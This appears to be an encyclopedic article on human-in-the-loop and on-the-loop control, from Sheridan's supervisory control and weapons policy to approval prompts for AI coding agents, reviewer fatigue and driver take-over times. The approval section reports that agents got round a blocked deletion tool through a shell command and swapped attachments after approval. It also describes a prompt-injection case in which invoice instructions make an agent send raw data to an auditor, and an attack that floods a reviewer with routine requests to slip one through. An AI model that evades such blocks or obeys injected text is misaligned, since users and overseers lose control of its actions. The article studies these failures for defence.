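# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of automated machines

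## What it means to be in, on or out of the control loop

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control are two ways for a person to govern an automated machine while it acts. A machine with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves the action. A machine with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If no person can intervene during the action, the human is out of the loop. Engineers, soldiers, lawyers and software companies use these phrases for aircraft, missile defences, cars and AI agents (programs built on AI models that carry out tasks on a computer), but do not always mean the same thing by them. People can also govern a machine before it starts, through its design, its instructions and the limits on where and how long it may run.

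### A control loop and its supervisor

A control loop is the repeated cycle in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses the result. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees reads the temperature of the room, switches the boiler on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5, and reads again. The boiler changes the temperature that the thermostat reads next, which completes the loop. Nobody approves each firing of the boiler. A person sets the temperature, notices if the room gets cold anyway, and then turns the dial or calls a plumber.

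A person who exercises supervisory control sets goals for a machine that runs its own control loop, monitors it and corrects it. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues described this kind of control in the 1970s while looking for better ways to work under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching their depth limits, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs there alone. Ordinary teleoperators, whose movements an operator commands directly, worked poorly in murky water and with signal delays. The group proposed adding a modest computer so that the machine could decide and act by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitored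 it remotely and occasionally operated it directly or reprogrammed it.

SUPERMAN, an experimental system in Sheridan's laboratory, shows how an operator and a computer can divide the work. In one program, a robot arm takes a nut off a bolt. The operator guides the arm to the nut, records the position with a button and enters a short list of commands. The arm then grips the nut, gives it half a turn and pulls. If the arm meets more than a set force, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm moves back, lets go and starts again. If it meets less, the nut is free and the computer returns control to the operator. The operator can interrupt at any point by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button. The arm runs a fast loop of turning, pulling and sensing force, and the operator runs a slower loop around it. Sheridan's group called this trading control, because the person hands a task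 over completely and takes it back by intervening. They contrasted it with sharing control, where the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time.

By 1983 this sort of work was common enough that the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### What happens if the person stays silent

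The term "supervisory control" does not specify how much a machine may do without the supervisor's input. A practical way to determine this for a given machine is to ask what happens if the supervisor does not respond.

Suppose an AI agent is freeing space on a company's server. It has found a large folder called "old_projects" that nobody has opened for two years, and its next step is to delete the folder. The employee responsible for the agent has just gone to lunch.

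If the employee is in the loop, the agent displays the delete command and waits. An hour later the folder is still there.

If the employee is on the loop, the agent displays the same command with a notice that it will run in sixty seconds unless somebody presses stop. Someone at the desk could stop the command, but nobody is there, so the agent deletes the folder.

If the employee is out of the loop, the agent deletes the folder and offers no way to stop the deletion, wherever the employee is.

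If the person says nothing, the deletion does not happen when they are in the loop but goes ahead when they are on it. When they are out of the loop, their objection has no effect until the deletion is over. All three versions could run on the same AI model, with only a few lines of the surrounding code changed.

Sheridan and Verplank drew finer distinctions with a scale of ten levels of automation. Engineers often cite the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below shortens its wording slightly and adds a column for silence.

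| Level | What the computer does | If the person stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
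| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

The line between in the loop and on the loop falls between level 5 of the scale, where the machine acts if the human approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the human vetoes in time. The screens at these two levels might look nearly identical, but if the human doesn't respond, the machine does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. Below level 5, the computer only advises, and the person carries out the action.

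Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place because the answer depends on how much work counts as one action. Someone who learns of a deletion afterwards cannot prevent it, so they are out of the loop for that deletion. But if the agent works through two hundred folders and sends a message after each, the person can stop it after the third, so they are on the loop for the job as a whole.

In aviation, in-the-loop and on-the-loop control are called management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, which Billings (1991) discussed in the NASA memorandum *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, the automation needs the pilot's agreement before it takes certain steps. Under management by exception, the automation does what the flight requires unless the pilot objects. Wilson, Swana and colleagues observe in *Humanwashing* (2026) that management by consent requires the pilot's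 involvement and therefore some awareness. Management by exception requires neither involvement nor awareness until something goes wrong.

A machine can have a human in the loop for some functions and not for others, so a claim that a weapon or an aircraft "has a human in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies the function. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, divide a weapon into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves but do not choose their targets. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous. For automation in general, Parasuraman and colleagues applied the idea of levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

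### From control engineering to drones and weapons

Control engineers used the word "loop" because their diagrams showed one. In Sheridan's diagram, a path connects sensors, computer and actuators, and a longer circuit extends it to a person. Military planners kept the term but applied it to a different cycle: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA).

The US Air Force included the move from "in" to "on" the loop in its Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan, a programme for drones up to 2047. The service's civilian and military heads approved the plan on 23 June 2009, according to *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (U.S. Air Force, 2009). The plan's list of assumptions has "man on the loop" in brackets after "supervisory control", so the planners treated the new phrase as another name for Sheridan's idea. They also predicted that people would increasingly be on the loop rather than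 in it, monitoring the execution of certain decisions and keeping the ability to override the aircraft instantly.

That promise fits badly with another forecast in the same part of the plan. The planners expected technology to cut the OODA loop to micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. A person could not override a decision made that quickly, but could still call off the rest of the mission.

A later Air Force plan for small drones made clearer which job each term referred to, with the same person on the loop for flying and in the loop for airstrikes. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the service's work on remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, wanted pilots to stop flying single aircraft by hand and go "on the loop", each in charge of a fleet that largely operated by itself. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, he told reporters that a human would still decide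 on airstrikes.

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It divides robotic weapons into three categories, a division it says people often make. A human-in-the-loop weapon can choose a target and attack it "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both while an operator oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both "without any human input or interaction".

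The organisation counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" if a human is out of the loop, or if a human is on the loop but supervises so little that the weapon is effectively out of anyone's control. A weapon would therefore still count as fully autonomous if its operator had a veto but no time to use it.

The US Department of Defense chose different terms the same year in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matches them to the loop terms. The directive calls an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and an out-of-the-loop weapon an "autonomous weapon system", though the second term also covers supervised weapons. The Pentagon therefore considers a weapon that selects and attacks targets autonomous however closely someone supervises it, whereas Human Rights Watch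 judges whether it is fully autonomous by the quality of the supervision.

### Other meanings of "in the loop"

Firlej and Taeihagh studied US policy on both weapons and cars, and in their classification they reserve "human-in-the-loop" for "constant and uninterrupted physical control over the system", such as a driver driving a car. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, instead use the phrase when the machine recommends an action, the human has time to evaluate it, and no action takes place without the human's approval. Firlej and Taeihagh are also inconsistent, because in their discussion of weapons they repeat the "only with a human command" wording, which a machine can satisfy with nobody steering it.

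In Firlej and Taeihagh's classification, the human does the operating when in the loop, and the system does the operating when the human is on the loop. An agent that chooses its next step and then waits for permission fits neither description, because the machine does the work but cannot proceed alone. For machines that propose their own actions, it is more useful to say that a human is in the loop when the machine needs their approval to act.

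Requiring human approval for each action does not work well for steering. A car keeps moving when the driver lets go of the wheel, so withholding approval does not stop it. Hobbs and Li accept this limit when they recommend human-in-the-loop control for discrete actions with long gaps between decisions, such as planning a trajectory, and suggest moving the human onto the loop where human decisions may not be fast enough. Nobody could approve each small correction of the wheel on a motorway, which is probably why writers on cars use "in the loop" to mean driving.

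Psychologists use "out of the loop" in yet another sense, to describe an operator who has lost track of what the machine is doing. They study how poorly such operators perform when they have to take over. A pilot with full power to override the autopilot can still be out of the loop in this sense.

### Control before the machine acts

In, on and out of the loop all describe real-time control, which people exercise by approving, steering or intervening while the machine is acting. Firlej and Taeihagh call this direct control and contrast it with indirect control, or control by design, which people exercise before the machine is in use. They count remote control as direct control, and it can put a person either in or on the loop depending on how the link works.

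Two imaginary weapons in their article make the difference clear.

A person decides in advance what Weapon A and Weapon B may select and engage, and each weapon then chooses the specific target. Nobody can override Weapon A after that point, so humans are out of the loop. Weapon B has an operator on the loop, who can override it but has very little time to do so. The two weapons still have a good deal in common, because a person set limits on both beforehand, and those limits may restrain Weapon B more than the operator's few seconds to veto an attack.

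Under US Directive 3000.09, designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US delegation defended the choice of "judgment" rather than "control" to an international group of government experts on autonomous weapons. It argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike exercises little if any judgment, while automation can itself put human judgment into effect. The point about reflexive approval is strong and applies to any approval system. The claim about automation holds only as far as the designers foresaw the situations the weapon meets. Firlej and Taeihagh note that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning in use.

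Their indirect control has two parts. The first is building and testing a system so that it behaves reliably and predictably and leaves operators room for judgment. The second is guidance written into a machine for cases such as an unavoidable car crash, which they call control by "ethical code" and describe as relatively undeveloped.

People can also control the agent on the server through decisions they make beforehand. The company can deny the agent's account permission to delete anything outside one directory, which is control by design. It can add a standing instruction, an order given before anyone knows which cases the machine will apply it to, such as "never delete a file that has no backup". It can also set operating limits, so that the agent runs only on this server, at night, for at most an hour. Within those bounds the agent has delegated authority, which is permission, given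 in advance, to make decisions. The employee can then be asleep and out of the loop while the company still governs much of what the agent does. The scholar Heather Roff similarly argues that control over weapons means rules and processes.

### Whether there is a loop at all

Wilson and colleagues think that the loop metaphor does more harm than good for most AI systems now in use. In a robot, they point out, information flows from the sensors and instructions flow back to the actuators, so the path forms a loop. A decision system has no such return path. For example, a bank's program for scoring loan applications draws on records from many sources and produces a verdict that isn't routinely sent back to them, so a clerk who signs the verdict is at the end of a process rather than in a loop.

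The everyday use of "in the loop" adds to the confusion. Someone who asks a colleague to keep them in the loop wants information and does not normally expect to act on it, whereas an engineer's control loop exists to change what the machine does. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase shifts from one meaning to the other, and that vendors and commentators benefit from the shift. They call this "humanwashing", after "greenwashing". They also see a legal incentive for it, since some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", and a nominal human reviewer may exempt a system from them.

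The claim that the loop is missing is right for the loan program but wrong for the agent on the server. The agent lists files, deletes a folder, checks how much space is free and uses the result to choose its next step, so it senses, decides, acts and senses again. Hobbs and Li say more generally that AI models make their decisions in a loop when they take actions based on observations of a system's state. Wilson and colleagues accept that robots contain real loops, and the agent has the same kind of loop although it has no body.

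Their other complaint, that the phrase reassures people without informing them, does not depend on whether a loop exists. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse on decision tasks and better on creative ones. This average reveals little about rare disasters, which are often the reason for wanting a reviewer, but it does weaken the assumption that adding a person automatically improves a decision.

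Wilson and colleagues prefer to ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect. They treat whether a machine acts unless halted or waits for an instruction to proceed as only one dimension among many. An employee who sees only "Delete old_projects? Yes / No" is in the loop, and so is one who also sees the list of files, the date of the last backup and the agent's reason for choosing that folder.

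## Approving each action before it happens

Approval is the strictest form of real-time control, since nothing happens until a person agrees to it. It is also common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 AI agent systems in use in April 2026 and found that 15 asked the user to approve individual operations while the agent worked. How well approval protects users depends on what they can see when they decide and how often they have to decide.

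### From proposal to release

An AI agent freeing space on a company's server proposes a command to delete the folder "old_projects". The program that runs the AI model, usually called the harness, holds the command back and shows it to an employee. The employee checks it against what they wanted and any information they have that the agent lacks, for instance that the folder holds the only copy of a contract. They click yes or no, and the harness runs or discards the command.

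Coding agents usually display the command itself, which is exact but can reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script.

The action that runs must be the one the person saw. If an agent can swap an attachment after the user approves an email, it can send an email the user never approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a separate monitor record the exact tool, file and recipient, so that the interface does not rely on the agent's description. It also recommends that the system check again if the tool, file or recipient changes after the review.

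A refusal can be ambiguous too. Someone who refuses the command to delete "old_projects" probably doesn't want the agent to remove the same files with a Python script. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that got round a block on their deletion tool by using an ordinary shell command. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They suggest that tools should let people say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach.

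Approving an action counts as control only if the person knows what the action will do, has enough time to think about it, and is free to say no. Pressure at work can take away that freedom even when the software stays the same. A developer with a deadline knows that each refusal may stall the job, and a manager may judge a clerk by how many cases the clerk clears in an hour.

### How much one person can review

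If a machine proposes N actions an hour and each review takes t seconds, the reviewer needs N × t / 60 minutes for each hour's proposals.

Hossain and colleagues measured t for simulated office agents. Each of their 80 volunteers used one of four interfaces to approve or refuse requests. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt that briefly described the action. It took 38.6 seconds when people also saw the user's original instructions, the exact details of the action and a full log of the agent's actions. When the interface organised the same facts around the action's consequences, it took 33.2 seconds. The table applies these times to machines of different speeds.

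| Proposals an hour | Conventional prompt | Facts organised by consequence | Full log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 60 | 16 minutes | 33 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 120 | 33 minutes | 66 minutes | 77 minutes |

If a machine makes 120 proposals an hour, a person who reads the full log falls 17 minutes behind for every hour it runs. The real workload is probably heavier. This calculation uses the median decision time, which is lower than the average because a few decisions are slow, and it omits the time people need to return to their own work after each interruption. Dozens of prompts for one job are not unusual. Wang and colleagues say that asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reorganise a program's login system can produce that many.

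Either the machine waits, which gives up much of the benefit of having it, or the person spends less time on each decision.

### What people do with the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97 of every 100 were safe and useful. The comparison with plans is also not quite fair, since people can reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. Still, the rejected plans show that the same population of users will push back when a choice they care about is described in a way they understand.

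Other figures from Anthropic are harder to explain by safe commands alone. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything, for instance by permitting every command that starts the Python interpreter. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

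Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may be no more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code the agents write. Of these, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

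Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents did not review actions more carefully either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. These findings are based on what developers reported about their own habits.

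Some of these habits lead to damage. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and counted a failure of user review among the causes in 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information for the user to judge the action; some reports involved both. People choose which accidents to post about, so the collection can't show how often they happen.

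### The planted command

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the prompt's text had changed.

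The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
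| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the check or the tester could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught few additional commands, partly because they did worst on the ones the check missed. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through. If they had refused 13.6% of both groups, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check let through, rather than 6. A second reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the first, but here the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. The calculation assumes that people would still have reviewed every command. Someone who saw only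 a few doubtful cases might have examined them more carefully.

In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Judging by Anthropic's numbers, the same could happen to a tester and the automated check, depending on how their decisions are combined. The pair stops 943 commands if either can block, 137 if both must object, and 143 if the person has the final say and keeps approving as the testers did, whatever the check reports. A block notice would surely change some minds, so 143 is a worst case for that last arrangement. A company could describe any of the three as automated checking with human review.

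There are good reasons to be cautious about the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a disk. Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its own product, making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and the catch rate is hard to judge without one, because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053.

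The company also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a company's customers depend on).

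### Fatigue and automation bias

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which repeated requests wear down the attention a person gives each one. Some of it may instead have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

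Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may account for part of this. Someone who has watched an agent get forty steps right has reason to expect the next one to be right too, and reading it carefully takes effort. That expectation is usually correct, but it is based on the machine's normal behaviour, and the purpose of approving each action is to catch the exceptions.

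Automation bias is harder to fix than fatigue, which a reviewer can relieve by resting or handing over to a colleague. It can affect even a well-rested reviewer who reads every word. If a system recommends a target and shows the evidence for it, the reviewer may examine that evidence closely and never look for evidence against it. Hossain and colleagues warn that a better interface could make the problem worse, because reviewers would be inclined to trust a confident but mistaken summary of an action's consequences in the same way. They want every statement in the summary to link to the recorded events behind it.

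Anthropic's experiment cannot show whether a tester who approved the command did not read it, read it and trusted the agent, or did not care.

People probably also look harder for danger when they expect to find it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of all requests were unsafe and each participant judged only twelve. With the conventional prompt, participants refused 45% of the unsafe requests, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and the people differed. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use, closer to one in a long session than to one in two.

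### Why asking more often can protect less

If each request uses up some attention, a system that asks about everything may protect its user less than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked this out in a simulation. A program called a guard gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer. The chance r that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests they have already handled:

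r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Each later request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, so the chance is 50% at the 50th request and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard scores it too low or because the reviewer is too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, so the guard misses fewer dangerous ones but the reviewer misses more. Turan varied the threshold to find the point at which the least danger got through.

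| Capacity C | Best share of actions to send for review | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a capacity of 25, the best policy sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer, and about 15 of those 80 arrive when the reviewer is at the minimum. If the guard sends all 125, about 60 arrive when the reviewer is at the minimum.

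The benefit of asking less often depends on the guard leaving out requests that are mostly harmless. If it dropped requests at random, asking about everything would still be best in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, and nobody catches an action that skips review.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of routine ones to wear out the human reviewer. The attack needed fewer routine actions when the guard sent a larger share of them for review. When the guard sent 88%, fifty routine actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of getting the malicious one approved. When it sent only 26%, the attack did not begin to work until the attacker had sent about a hundred routine actions.

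Turan makes clear that these results describe a model. Its formula assumes that reviewers tire and do not recover during breaks. The 125 actions are deliberately difficult, and one person decided which of them were dangerous. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic's fresh testers caught about one command in six. The percentages are therefore not estimates for any real office. The argument about attention assumes only that reviewing tires people and that something can sort the requests reasonably well beforehand.

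### A harmless step in a harmful sequence

Even a rested and suspicious reviewer can approve something harmful if the harm doesn't show in the action itself. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that must reconcile a company's supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions (an attack called prompt injection), and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

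Everything in that request is in order. The agent may send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. But the email breaks the user's instruction because of what the agent put into the file several steps earlier, which the reviewer cannot see in the prompt. In Turan's shorter example, an agent reads a password, writes it to a file anyone can open, and then publishes the file.

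Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information helps, using both sequences like this one and plainly forbidden requests. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, 43.3% when the interface added the exact details of the action, and 32.5% with the user's instructions and a full log. The fourth interface contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement. In this case, the statement was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. With this interface, participants approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

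Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain, because only 20 people used each interface and the statistical range includes no effect. The statement was no better than the log for sequences that depended on a link across several steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests as information was added, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the statement.

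The two interfaces that showed fuller information at least doubled the time each decision took, so improving the prompts without reducing their number adds to the review load.

### Approving targets

The same problems matter far more when the machine recommends people or buildings to attack. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified about them on 16 September 2026 at the *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge what the system recommends. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, as Military Times reported. She also said AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

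The commission opened the hearing with a 2004 case from Iraq that involved no AI. Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An officer approving a recommendation on a screen would probably have known that someone was firing a machine gun from a car, but not that one of the men looked panicked.

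Other witnesses disagreed about how much of the problem comes from AI. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish after a strike whether anyone exercised real judgment beforehand. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, pointed out that AI can also help verify intelligence, and that commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable before any system runs. If their limit is too loose, even an attentive approver who applies it correctly will approve strikes that harm too many civilians.

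Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted people to focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on how it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He noted that statistical systems can produce very different results when their input changes slightly. This makes the approver's job harder, because a long run of good recommendations is weak evidence that the next one will be good.

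None of this testimony measures how often people approve wrong targets. Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon checks the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without those checks, nobody can calculate an error rate for targeting like the one Anthropic calculated for dangerous commands.

### When approval works

Approval works best when there are few decisions, each one matters, and the person can understand what they are deciding. The server agent could make one request to delete two hundred folders, listing each folder with its size and the dates it was last opened and backed up, instead of asking about each folder separately. The employee can read that list in ten minutes and notice the one folder that should stay.

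This shortens the review and leaves more time for each decision. A reviewer needs an hour to approve 120 actions at thirty seconds each, but only twenty minutes to make four decisions at five minutes each.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve privileged commands and access to secrets without close review. This may only be because cautious people are more likely to inspect diffs, but a diff does give a reviewer something specific to check.

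Some effects are easier to judge after a trial run. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can run an obscure command without asking, and the user later reviews which files it added, altered or deleted instead of trying to predict this from the command. This works only for actions that the system can undo. Reading a password or sending an email cannot be undone, so those actions still need a decision beforehand.

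Approving a plan has a similar gap, because the plan covers only what the agent expected to do. If the backup turns out to be corrupt, the employee approved the deletions on a false assumption, so the agent needs to stop and ask again.

Fewer approvals also mean that something else has to govern the other actions. Rules written in advance could do this, but they do not necessarily protect people better. In a study of 113 people without a software background, those who set their own rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than those who approved each one (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). People can also let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. Experienced Claude Code users tend to work this way, approving more actions automatically but interrupting more often.

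## Watching a machine and intervening in time

A supervisor who is on the loop watches a machine that acts without prompting them or waiting for them. To prevent harm, they have to notice that something is going wrong and stop it in time.

### How long an intervention takes

An intervention has five stages. The supervisor notices a sign of trouble, works out what it means, decides what to do and acts. The action then needs time to take effect. The intervention prevents the harm only if these times add up to less than the time available:

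notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time until harm

The time until harm starts at the first sign the supervisor could have seen and ends when the damage would occur if nobody intervened.

Suppose the AI agent on the company's server gives 60 seconds' notice before it deletes the folder "old_projects". An employee takes 20 seconds to notice the message, 25 to remember what the folder contains, 5 to decide and 2 to press stop, and the harness takes 1 more to cancel the command. The total is 53 seconds, so the folder is not deleted. If the employee had been reading an email and noticed the message 10 seconds later, the agent would have deleted the folder.

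The last stage matters more in a car, which keeps moving while it brakes. Researchers usually measure the first four stages together as take-over time, which runs from a warning or hazard to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean take-over times, which averaged 2.72 seconds.

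If a car driving itself along a motorway at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) fails to react to a stationary lorry, and the driver takes 2.72 seconds to brake, the car travels 82 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 30² / (2 × 8) = 56 metres, so the car needs 138 metres in all to stop.

The same calculation can be done in seconds. At 30 metres a second, the car would reach a lorry 138 metres away in 4.6 seconds. The driver takes 2.72 seconds to react, which leaves 1.88 seconds. At full speed, the car would cover its braking distance in that time, so the driver must start braking by then to stop before the lorry. If the driver could first see the lorry from 120 metres and took as long to react, the car would hit it at about 61 km/h.

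The table shows how much the stopping distance depends on the driver. The times in the first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues' results.

| Driver | Take-over time | Distance before braking | Distance to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average in urgent situations | 2.25 s | 68 m | 124 m |
| Average overall | 2.72 s | 82 m | 138 m |
| Average overall, plus the delay from a handheld device | 4.05 s | 122 m | 178 m |
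| Twice the overall average | 5.44 s | 163 m | 219 m |

A system that gives drivers only the average time to take over would leave many of them without enough. Mean takeover times in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the slowest responses are the most likely to end in a crash. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Most of the studies tested the same people more than once, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over.

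Some drivers, however, responded slowly by choice. When drivers had more time, they took 1.35 seconds longer on average, perhaps to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where the lack of real danger may also have made people less hurried. Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a short take-over time as a goal in itself, because several studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard. They would rather give drivers more time, for instance by using longer-range sensors.

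### Why watching is hard

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it affects people who are trying to pay attention and have nothing else to do.

Most supervisors also have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a simple flight simulation in which they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. Participants were supposed to catch the faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% throughout for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. Participants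 caught about 82% of the missed faults when reliability varied and about 33% when it was constant.

In a second experiment, participants had only the engine gauges to watch, and they detected the faults missed earlier very well. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, and people missed the faults when they had to divide their attention. "Complacency" may be a harsh word for this, because it is sensible for someone with three tasks to look least often at the one that seems to run without help, even though they will still miss the failure.

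A supervisor can also see everything a machine is doing and not understand it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants chose routes for a car journey under five conditions. In one, they had no help. In the other four, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) gave advice, acted with their consent, acted unless they vetoed it, or decided everything by itself. The system then failed, and the participants had to decide alone.

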